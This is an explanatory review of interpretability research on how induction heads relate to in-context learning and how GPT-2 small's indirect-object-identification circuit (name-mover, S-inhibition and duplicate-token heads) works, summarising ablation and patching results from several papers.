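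Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, because the compute needed to test every head grows faster than the model. The number of heads increases roughly with $N^{0.33}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, and the compute needed to test each head increases with $N$. The total therefore grows roughly with $N^{1.33}$, so a model ten times larger takes about 21 times as much compute to test. The paper's best-known hypothesis is that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. The evidence for it is mainly correlations, such as when each develops during training, and Olsson and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and indirect.

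Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied the question in a much larger model, OPT-66B. They removed up to 70% of the attention heads and 20% of the MLPs with little loss of performance on a range of tasks, according to Crosbie and Shutova's summary. Some of the most important heads also had high prefix-matching scores. But Bansal and colleagues didn't disable the induction heads as a group, so this overlap couldn't show whether those heads mattered because they performed induction.

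### Removing ten heads from Llama-3-8B

Crosbie and Shutova disabled induction heads as a group in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and measured few-shot accuracy. They ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages over unrelated text. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so 1% is about ten.

One of their tasks was to recognise a pattern in four letters. A sequence such as "X H X H", which repeats a pair, has the label "Foo", and a sequence with no pattern, such as "Z E W F", has the label "Bar". After ten labelled examples the model has to label a new sequence. Guessing gives 50%, and the models did about that well without examples. With ten examples, their accuracy was:

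| Intervention | Llama-3-8B, 1% of heads | Llama-3-8B, 3% | InternLM2-20B, 1% | InternLM2-20B, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 91.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Remove the top induction heads | 59.7% | 51.5% | 73.4% | 72.5% |
| Block only their induction attention pattern | 65.3% | 58.7% | 72.1% | 61.2% |
| Remove random heads from the same layers | 85.9% | 79.7% | 86.9% | 84.1% |

In Llama-3-8B, removing ten induction heads lowered performance by 31.6 percentage points, while removing ten random heads lowered it by 5.4. Removing induction heads also had the larger effect in InternLM2-20B, but the difference was smaller.

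In other tasks the model had to label pairs of words by category, for example a fruit followed by an animal. Crosbie and Shutova kept "mango monkey" out of the examples when the question was "mango shark", so the model couldn't rely on matching the word "mango". With ten examples, Llama-3-8B labelled 99.4% of such pairs correctly. Accuracy was 96.2% without the top 1% of induction heads and 69.4% without the top 3%, compared with 98.3% when 3% of heads were removed at random. The model's highest-scoring induction head, 15.30, may show how this works. At the end of the word "grape", it attended to words that had followed other fruits earlier in the prompt, which is the looser kind of matching that Olsson and colleagues had proposed.

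The researchers also used ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. A model can do fairly well on these with no examples, so they measured the gain from adding ten. On a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores wiped out 63.8% of Llama-3-8B's gain, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film reviews the loss was 113%, meaning that the model without those heads did worse with ten examples than the intact model did with none. Hate-speech detection was the one task where removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random ones. On the other tasks, accuracy without examples fell less than accuracy with them, so the removal mostly damaged the model's use of examples and not its general language ability.

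Crosbie and Shutova take the similar effect of blocking the attention pattern as evidence that these heads contribute through induction. But in the letter tasks, the block stopped tokens from attending to the labels, line breaks and colons that had followed similar tokens. The label always follows a colon, so the last colon in the prompt could no longer attend to the labels of the examples. This would also have disrupted a head that used those labels for something other than induction, such as identifying the task.

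In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern did more harm than removing the heads. One possible reason is that a blocked head still writes to the residual stream. Its attention moves to other tokens, and what it copies from them may push the model towards a wrong answer.

### Heads that carry the task

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) asked whether induction heads or function-vector heads contribute more to few-shot accuracy. They tested 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

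Yin and Steinhardt scored every head for how much its output conveys the task. The method, which comes from earlier research, has three steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot: cold, big: small" becomes "hot: small, big: cold" and the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
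3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises.

$$\text{function-vector score} = P_{\text{patched}}(y) - P_{\text{shuffled}}(y)$$

If the model gives "short" a probability of 0.04 after "tall:" in the shuffled prompt, and 0.10 with the head's average patched in, the head's score on that prompt is the increase, 0.06. The average is taken over many prompts with different words, so it mainly reflects the task they share. Yin and Steinhardt checked this by summing the averages of the top function-vector heads and inserting the sum a third of the way through the model. In most of the models, though not in Pythia-2.8B, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

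In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors. In the other five, the overlap between the two groups was between 5% and 15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

Even a small overlap can distort an ablation. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so an overlap of 15% is three heads. Disabling the 20 strongest induction heads therefore also disables three of the strongest function-vector heads, which could be responsible for most of the damage. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt used what they call ablation with exclusion. When they disabled induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa.

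They disabled between 1% and 20% of each model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested accuracy on 19 language tasks not used to compute the function-vector scores. Each prompt had ten examples. Without exclusion, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads did, and disabling function-vector heads reduced it even more. With exclusion, the effect of disabling induction heads shrank to about that of random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two groups mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

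The order was reversed for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads lowered this difference more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, disabling either group had no clearly larger effect than disabling random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the strong effects in Olsson's small models, but the attention-only models among those had at most three layers, and the smallest Pythia model has six.

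### What could explain the disagreement?

Yin and Steinhardt attribute the different conclusion of earlier studies to the measure of in-context learning, the overlap between the two kinds of head, and the size of the models. They think the measure matters most. Their explanation fits well with the work of Olsson and colleagues, who measured the token-loss difference and had their best evidence from very small models.

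This explanation fits Crosbie and Shutova's results less well. They also measured few-shot accuracy, and their two models, with 8 and 20 billion parameters, are larger than any Yin and Steinhardt tested. Neither the measure nor the scale can therefore account for their results, so the remaining possible explanations are the overlap and the tasks.

The overlap is a plausible explanation, because Crosbie and Shutova selected heads by prefix matching alone and may have removed some that also carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt also found that disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling random ones when they did not exclude heads that carry function vectors.

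The tasks differ as well. In the letter task, the answer is always one of two meaningless labels that are already in the prompt, and a model can find it by looking for a similar sequence and copying its label. This is close to what an induction head does on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt's main results are averages over 19 tasks, so induction heads could be essential for a few of those tasks without changing the average much. Repeating the letter tasks with exclusion would help separate these two explanations. If the accuracy of Llama-3-8B still collapsed, the cause would have to be the task.

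Exclusion also favours function-vector heads because of how heads are scored. A head gets a high function-vector score if it raises the probability of the right answer in a few-shot prompt, which is almost what the ablation tests. The induction score instead measures attention to certain positions in random text. Using different tasks for scoring and testing protects against heads that only suit particular tasks, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

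Some heads score highly on both the induction and function-vector measures. Yin and Steinhardt attribute these heads' effect on few-shot accuracy to function vectors, but excluding the heads from the induction group can't show which of the two functions the model was using. Their best argument is that function-vector heads without high induction scores matter a great deal on their own, so a head doesn't need to be a strong induction head to contribute to few-shot accuracy.

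Yin and Steinhardt's distinction between function-vector heads and induction heads depends on the random-token test, which isn't a reliable way to find heads that copy whole words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* argues that these heads may be more widely relevant to in-context learning than heads that copy single tokens. If some of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt count as function-vector heads without strong induction copy whole words, they may be doing induction that the test misses.

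### The same split in grown and looped models

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations with exclusion on three models they had trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters. The second was a grown model, which began training with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers from its middle. The third was a looped model, which runs the text through the same block of eight layers twice and so does 36 layers' worth of processing with 28 distinct layers.

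All three models showed the split that Yin and Steinhardt had found. Disabling function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than disabling induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. But when the researchers disabled a larger share of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Since all three models process text through the same number of layers, size alone can't determine how much a model relies on induction heads, and the way it acquires its depth also matters.

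In the grown model, the cause may be the duplication itself, since copying layers also copies their induction heads. Kapl and colleagues traced the model's 12 strongest induction heads back through training and found that ten descended from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication.

Their results also suggest why the two measures disagree. The researchers disabled 9% of the heads and recorded how much the loss rose at each position in a text. Without function-vector heads, the loss rose early and then stayed at about the same higher level, whereas without induction heads, the extra loss kept growing as the text went on. The token-loss difference subtracts a late loss from an early one, so an equal increase at both positions cancels out. The measure therefore mainly detects increases that grow through the text, as they do when induction heads are disabled.

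The problem in the arithmetic example actually occurred with the looped model. It had a larger token-loss difference than the ordinary model, but its loss was higher even at the end of the text. It gained more from context partly because its predictions were worse to begin with. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it did better than the ordinary model when both were given examples, although the ordinary model had nearly caught up with eight examples.

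### Recalling a list and imitating speech

The evidence for induction heads is much less disputed for copying tasks. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 14 letters, each followed by a repetition of the same list, and then a new list to repeat. They measured how often a model that had just recalled one letter went on to the next letter in the list. The probability was 0.98 for the intact Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Disabling the top 50 induction heads reduced it to 0.28, while disabling 50 random heads reduced it only to 0.90.

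The contrast disappears when too many heads are disabled. With 100 disabled, the figures were 0.12 for induction heads and 0.21 for random ones. In the base version of the same model, disabling 25 random heads did slightly more harm than disabling 25 induction heads. The random heads came from anywhere outside the top 300 for induction and were not matched by layer, so this control is looser than Crosbie and Shutova's.

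Several of the same researchers tested a simpler form of recall in *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026). They repeated a token several times among random tokens and measured how much probability the model gave to the tokens that had followed it. Across four transformers and four ablation sizes, disabling induction heads lowered this probability more than disabling random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons. The differences were tiny, with a median of 0.000035, because the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

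Mamba, a model with no attention heads, showed the same preference for the token that came next. Disabling a small fraction of its internal channels weakened that preference. Transformers seem to depend on induction heads for this kind of recall, but other architectures can learn it without them.

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) extended the ablations to speech. The researchers used SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on a mixture of text and recorded speech converted into tokens. They showed it a written sentence and a spoken version of it, then a second written sentence to read aloud. The two sentences had no words in common. The model did far better with one such example than with none, so it was learning the task from the prompt.

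The researchers scored each head for prefix matching on speech tokens and on text tokens. Half of the top 50 heads for speech were also in the top 50 for text. Disabling either group of 50 removed most of the benefit of the examples, and disabling only the 25 heads specific to speech did about as much harm. Disabling the 25 specific to text did less harm, and disabling 50 random heads had little effect.

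This shows that heads with an induction-like attention pattern are necessary for the task, but not whether they help by performing induction. Pouw and colleagues didn't exclude function-vector heads, so their result is open to the same objection as Crosbie and Shutova's. They also used zero ablation, which may have caused additional damage.

### Training a model without rewarding copying

Even if induction heads do little for few-shot learning in a finished model, they may have been necessary for it to develop. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later declined, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction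 head.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that some heads learn induction, a simple mechanism, as a step towards a better one that later replaces it. The second is that these heads keep doing induction but take on other functions, so their attention spreads out and their induction scores fall. They favour the first, though it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Disabling heads in a trained model can't test either conjecture, because the heads have developed by then.

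*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) intervened in training instead. Its method, Hapax, leaves out the loss on any token that an induction head could have predicted. In "Mrs Dursley waved at Mrs Dursley", the loss on the second "Dursley" is left out because it follows "Mrs", just as the first one did. The loss on the second "Mrs" is kept because "at" has not occurred before. The model still sees the whole text, but training doesn't reward it for copying.

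The researchers trained two models with 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax, which ignored 31.7% of the tokens. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time and the Hapax model 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random, scored 93.5%, so the smaller amount of training signal doesn't explain the Hapax model's low score. During training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with one of the Hapax model's heads. Six of the Hapax model's ten best prefix-matching heads lowered the score of the token they should have copied.

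The Hapax model could still do few-shot learning. On 34 tasks whose answers a model has to produce rather than copy, such as translating a word, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the Hapax model 19.5%. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When the researchers removed examples containing the right answer, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the Hapax model rose to 22.1%. The Hapax model was better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a statistically significant difference. Both models began to learn these tasks at about the same time, and function-vector heads formed in both.

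The token-loss difference, however, improved abruptly early in the ordinary model's training, as in Olsson's models, but got worse in the Hapax model. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied, the ordinary model's abrupt improvement disappeared and the two models' curves were statistically indistinguishable. The abrupt improvement that first linked induction heads to in-context learning therefore seems to have been mostly an improvement in copying.

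The number of induction heads also falls when a model has another way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models of 1.7 billion parameters with a separate component for copying. On sequences of 128 tokens, their ordinary attention layers had four active induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in standard models.

These results count against the strong form of the stepping-stone conjecture, in which many induction heads must form abruptly before a model can learn tasks from examples. They don't rule out a weaker form, because Hapax reduced copying without eliminating it. A stricter version of Hapax also ignored tokens that resembled earlier ones, which left out more than half of the training text. Its final accuracy on repeated random tokens was 89% below the ordinary model's, compared with 66% below for standard Hapax. Among tasks with significant differences, it did worse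 than the ordinary model on most of those where the examples could contain the answer, but better on 16 of the 26 where they couldn't.

The main comparison uses one random seed for each model. Two more seeds, run on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, gave similar trends, as did a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters. Accuracy was low throughout, and the Hapax model averaged only 6.1% on translation. Larger models can learn much harder tasks from examples, and induction heads may still matter for how those abilities develop.

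## How do name-mover heads produce the right name?

A name-mover head attends from the last token of a prompt to a name earlier in the text and raises that name's score. It would do the same for any name it attended to, so getting the right name depends on where the head attends. In GPT-2 small, that depends on a second group, the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name-mover heads away from a name that has occurred twice. Wang and colleagues found both groups by working backwards from the model's output, looking at each stage for earlier heads that affected the ones they had just found.

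### The task and its prompts

Every indirect object identification (IOI) prompt names two people and then repeats one of them. The repeated person, the subject, gives something to the other person or speaks to them. The model has to supply the name of that other person, the indirect object. Four positions have labels:

| Label | Position | In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
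|---|---|---|
| IO | The name to be predicted | "Mary" |
| S1 | First occurrence of the repeated name | The first "John" |
| S2 | Second occurrence of the repeated name | The second "John" |
| END | The last token | The final "to" |

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, such as "While [B] and [A] were working at the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". In 13 templates the subject gives something, and in the other two the subject speaks to the other person after an argument. They took the names from a list of 100 English first names and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each name, place and object is a single token, so prompts from the same template line up token by token.

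Each template has two versions. In the BABA version the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave …"), and in the ABBA version it comes second, as in the sentence about Mary and John. With both versions included, a head can't get every prompt right by always copying the first name, because that name is the wrong answer on every BABA prompt.

The reference prompts, which supply the replacement values for ablation and patching, use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing marks one of the earlier names as the right answer.

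GPT-2 small does well at the task by the measure Wang and colleagues chose, the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases. But it gave that name an average probability of only 49%. The logit difference covers only the two names, so a model can strongly prefer "Mary" to "John" and still give much of its probability to other words.

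Published accuracy figures for the task therefore depend on what counts as correct. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on IOI prompts. A stricter criterion, such as requiring the right name to outrank the whole vocabulary and not just the other name, could explain the gap. Differences between the prompts could also contribute.

### Three steps and 26 heads

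Wang and colleagues describe the model's solution as a three-step algorithm:

1. Identify all the names so far: Mary, John, John.
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once: John.
3. Output the name that remains: Mary.

"Interpretability in the Wild" attributes these steps to duplicate-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name-mover heads, in that order. The match is loose for the first step, because no group of heads lists the names, and duplicate-token heads detect only that a token has occurred before. Four more groups support these three or work against them. The table lists all 26 heads in roughly the order in which they act.

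| Class | Heads | Position where they act | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | The token after S1 | Copy information about S1 one position forward |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attend to S1 and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Attend to the token after S1 and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Attend to S2 and steer name-mover heads away from the repeated name |
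| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Attend to IO and raise its score |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | Take over when the name-mover heads are out of action |

The circuit includes each head only at the position shown. Head 9.9 also runs at all the other tokens, including "store", but the explanation doesn't cover what it does there. The circuit contains 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

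Sources differ on the number of heads. Wang and colleagues give 28 in the abstract on the conference website but 26 in the text of the paper, and their appendix lists the 26 above. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, use a version with 18 heads in six classes, which is the number left without the eight backup heads. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tests the last three groups in the table by disabling them in combination, and it assigns the same heads to each group as the table does.

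### Which heads write the answer?

Wang and colleagues first searched for heads that affect the logits directly. They used path patching to replace each head's output at END, one head at a time, with its output on the matching three-name prompt, and averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect on the logit difference. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced it. Replacing the output of 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it, which is how the negative name-mover heads were found.

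This intervention shows that the three heads push the prediction towards "Mary" and away from "John", but not how. A head could do this by copying "Mary", or by detecting "John" and making it less likely. Wang and colleagues proposed that the heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to, and tested this in three ways.

At the last token (END), the three name-mover heads place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object (IO). Attention spread evenly over the 14 tokens of the sentence about Mary and John would give each token about 0.07.

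They then compared how much attention a head pays to a name with how strongly it writes in favour of that name. Let $h$ be the head's output at END, and let $u_N$ be the final matrix's vector for the name $N$. The strength is the dot product of the two, and the formula for a head's output splits it into one term for each position $j$:

$$h \cdot u_N = \sum_j A_{\text{END},\,j}\,\left(x_j W_{OV}\right)\cdot u_N$$

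If the head copies names, the term for the position of $N$ should be large and the others small, so the strength should rise in proportion to the attention on $N$. Wang and colleagues plotted strength against attention for both names over 500 prompts, adding together the attention to S1 and S2 for the repeated name, and found a correlation above 0.81. These dot products are not exact contributions to the logits, because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before applying the final matrix. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of approximating that step and got similar correlations.

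A correlation across ordinary runs leaves room for other explanations, since something else in the prompt could affect both the attention and the output. The third check avoids this by using the head's weights and ignoring where the head attends:

1. Take the residual-stream vector at a name, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's output-value matrix, which gives what the head would write if all its attention were on that name.
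3. Apply the final rescaling and the final matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Count a success if the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

A head's copy score is the share of samples in which the name is among the five tokens the head promotes most. Over 1,000 samples, all three name-mover heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This comparison is more informative than one with chance, because five tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000 would include the name only once in 10,000 tries.

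The copy score is computed from the name's vector near the start of the model, but name-mover heads read that position after nine or ten layers have added to it. A high score therefore shows that a head would copy the name from the early vector, but not what it does with the information added later. The score also covers only names. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 also pass the random-token test for induction heads, so "name-mover" describes what they do on these prompts and may be too narrow for what they do elsewhere.

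### Why the choice has to come through the query

A head that copies whatever it attends to will produce the right name only if it attends to the right name. We can work out where the information for that choice must enter by comparing two prompts:

- When Mary and John went to the store, **John** gave a drink to
- When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to

The right answer is "Mary" for the first prompt and "John" for the second, but the prompts are identical up to the comma. No position can receive information from later ones, so the residual streams at the first "Mary" and the first "John" are the same in both prompts, and so are the keys and values that a name-mover head computes there. If the head attends more to the first "Mary" in one prompt and the first "John" in the other, the difference can come only from its query, which it computes at END.

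The key at the second occurrence of the name could carry a signal that the name is a repeat, and so affect how much attention the head pays to that position. But it can't affect the balance of attention between the two names in the first clause.

Wang and colleagues also concentrated on the queries, though for less strict reasons. The value side already seemed to be plain copying, and they thought IO comes too early in the prompt for its key to hold much information about the task. They didn't test either point by patching keys or values.

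### Four heads that redirect attention

Wang and colleagues used path patching again to find what shapes the name-mover heads' queries. They replaced one earlier head's output at END with its output from the three-name prompt, and let the change reach only those queries. The logit difference dropped significantly when they patched head 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 or 8.10.

When Wang and colleagues patched all four heads at once, the name-mover heads paid more attention to S1 and less to IO. The four are called "S-inhibition" heads because they normally reduce the attention that name-mover heads pay to the subject. They do this with two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first occurred.

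The four heads share the work unevenly. In a further test, Wang and colleagues let only the circuit's heads work normally and fixed all the others at their averages over three-name prompts. They then disabled the S-inhibition heads as well, either all four or all but one:

| S-inhibition heads still working | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| 7.3 | 0.43 |
| 8.6 | 0.86 |
| 7.9 | 0.92 |
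| 8.10 | 1.01 |

With all four heads removed, the circuit scores the two names almost equally. Even the strongest head restores only part of the difference by itself, and head 7.3 restores very little.

These experiments show that the S-inhibition heads are necessary for the model's preference. Zhang and Nanda's patching experiment showed that they are also sufficient to restore that preference after a name replacement.

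### Mary and John, step by step

Both stages act at the final "to", the END position in the example. In layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" and write a signal into the residual stream at "to". In layers 9 and 10, the name-mover heads compute their queries from that residual stream. The signal makes "John" a poor match, so the name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary". They copy "Mary" into the residual stream, and the final matrix turns this into a higher logit for "Mary".

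An example with invented numbers shows how much a name-mover head's output depends on the S-inhibition signal. Suppose that the head gives each of the three name tokens in the prompt an attention score of 3 and each of the other 11 tokens a score of 0, and that the signal lowers the scores of both "John" tokens to 0. Suppose also that the head adds 5 times a name's share of its attention to that name's logit.

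| | Without the signal | With the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to "Mary" | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Attention to "John", both occurrences | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Attention to the other tokens | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Added to Mary's logit | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Added to John's logit | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Contribution to the logit difference | −1.4 | +2.7 |

Without the signal from the S-inhibition heads, a name-mover head that gives every name the same score will copy mostly the wrong name, because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. The S-inhibition heads have to offset this bias before the head can favour "Mary". The bias is weaker in GPT-2 small than in the toy example, since removing these heads reduces the circuit's preference for "Mary" to about zero but not below it.

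Models go through a stage during training in which they favour the repeated name. *Detection Without Suppression* followed 15 training runs in two model families and found that performance on IOI fell below chance before it recovered. In Pythia-160M, accuracy during this dip was 41%. The researchers then replaced the second occurrence of the repeated name with a name that was not a repeat. During the dip, this moved the logit difference by 0.94 toward the right answer, so the repetition had been hurting performance. After the recovery, the same replacement moved it by 4.13 toward the wrong one, because the model had come to rely on the repetition to choose the right name.

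The title refers to the researchers' explanation that models learn to detect the repeated name before they learn to suppress it. Part of their evidence comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. At S2, the probe classified the name as repeated or not with 99% accuracy, even while the model was getting most prompts wrong. A probe on an untrained model already reached about 89%, so the 99% figure is less impressive than it looks. The patching result is stronger evidence because it shows that the repetition changed the prediction.

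By the end of training, disabling the S-inhibition heads in this study reduced the logit difference 10.8 times as much as disabling the name-mover heads. This comparison may understate the contribution of the name-mover heads, because other heads could take over the copying when the name-mover heads are disabled, as happens in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads may also steer some of these replacement heads.

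### Where the evidence is thinner

Interventions support the two central causal claims, that the name-mover heads write the answer and that the S-inhibition heads steer them. The evidence that name-mover heads work by copying comes from attention patterns, a correlation and the weights. These three sources agree closely, and the copy score doesn't depend on the wording of the IOI prompts, so "name mover" is probably the best-supported label in the circuit.

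The task depends on the MLPs, but their role has not been explained yet. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in their main experiments. When they disabled the first MLP alone, the logit difference changed sign, so the model preferred the repeated name. Disabling any other single MLP had little effect, but disabling all the others together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. Only attention heads can carry a name from one position to another, so the MLPs must contribute in another way, whether by preparing the vectors that the heads read or by processing what the heads write.

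Haklay and colleagues tried to automate the labelling of heads. They gave an AI agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, the heads of several published circuits and had it work out what each one does. The agent could inspect attention patterns, convert internal vectors into vocabulary scores and patch activations between prompts it designed. A second model then compared the agent's explanations with those that human researchers had published. The agent did fairly well across six tasks, including IOI in GPT-2 small, but its explanations seldom matched the human ones completely.

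Haklay and colleagues warn against treating this as independent support for the labels, because Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial cues. The human labels can also be wrong or incomplete, and a label based on a narrow set of prompts may not describe what the head does on other text. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 examples of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

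The same caution applies to the S-inhibition heads, because their effect on the name-mover heads is better established than their own behaviour. They give an average of 0.51 of their attention to S2, but Wang and colleagues say that they don't understand what produces this pattern. The S-inhibition heads reduce the name-mover heads' attention to S1 without attending to S1 directly, so information about where the name first occurred must already be present at S2 when they read from it.

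## What do duplicate-token heads contribute, and how well is their role established?

Duplicate-token heads attend from the second occurrence of a token to the first. On IOI prompts they seem to supply information about where the repeated name first occurred, which the S-inhibition heads use to direct the name-mover heads' attention. Induction heads supply similar information by another route. Path patching gives good evidence that both groups matter, but it is less clear what the duplicate-token heads write, or which heads in GPT-2 small count as duplicate-token heads.

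### Two routes to the first "John"

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the earlier heads that affect the S-inhibition heads, which attend mostly to S2. The most important effects came through the S-inhibition heads' values, and no head had a significant direct effect through the queries. Four heads at S2 had these effects through the values, and they formed two pairs with different attention patterns.

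In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John", which is the usual pattern of an induction head. To find the previous-token heads that the induction heads depend on, Wang and colleagues patched the induction heads' keys at "went". Two heads, 2.2 and 4.11, had a clear effect. On random tokens, these two attend more to the previous token than any other heads in the model do.

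Olsson and colleagues described another way for GPT-2 to do induction, in which an earlier head passes on a position through the induction head's query. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect these queries at S2 and found no significant effect, so the previous-token route is better supported on IOI prompts.

Wang and colleagues included heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 in the circuit on weaker evidence. These heads act through the S-inhibition heads' keys and spread their attention over more tokens, so the researchers call them "fuzzy". Head 5.8, for example, gives the token after S1 less than 0.1 of its attention. The researchers guess that these heads amplify the signal from the other four. Oddly, heads 0.1 and 3.0 also act through the keys, but there they work against the right answer.

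### Induction heads as pointers

At the second "John" (S2), an induction head would normally raise the score of "went". That doesn't help with the task, because the model has to produce a name four tokens later, at the final "to". The S-inhibition heads instead read the vector the induction head writes at S2. This vector depends on where the induction head attended, so it can point to the first "John" regardless of its effect on the score of "went". Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the vector encodes the location.

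GPT-2 small has other induction heads that are not in the circuit, and one reason may be that too little of the text repeats to activate them. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared heads 5.5 and 5.1 on random sequences. When only one token matched an earlier one, 5.5 gave about 0.7 of its attention to the token after the earlier occurrence, while 5.1 gave less than 0.3. With two or more matching tokens, 5.1 gave more than 0.7. In the sentence about Mary and John, "and" comes before the first "John" and a comma before the second, so only one token matches and 5.1 would probably respond weakly.

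### Which name, and where it was

The signal from the S-inhibition heads could identify the repeated name by the name itself (a token signal, "avoid John") or by the place where it first occurred (a position signal, "avoid the second name"). The two normally identify the same name, so Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from other prompts.

The table illustrates this with the prompt about Mary and John, but the logit differences are averages over the whole set of prompts.

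| Prompt that supplies the S-inhibition outputs | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | John | Second name | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to | Unrelated name | Second name | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Mary | Second name | 1.77 |
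| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | John | First name | −0.99 |
| When Tom and Alice went to the store, Tom gave a drink to | Unrelated name | First name | −1.96 |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Mary | First name | −3.16 |

When the signals conflict, position wins. With the token signal for "John" and the position signal for the first name, the model switches to "John", although the token signal alone would have favoured "Mary". A simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

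$$LD \approx 2.31\,s_{pos} + 0.99\,s_{tok}$$

Here $s_{pos}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other, and $s_{tok}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the prompt. The position signal therefore has more than twice the weight of the token signal.

Wang and colleagues then patched the duplicate-token and induction heads together. Changing the position signal in their outputs lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop. This is strong evidence that the position signal comes from these two groups, though patching them together can't show how much each group contributes.

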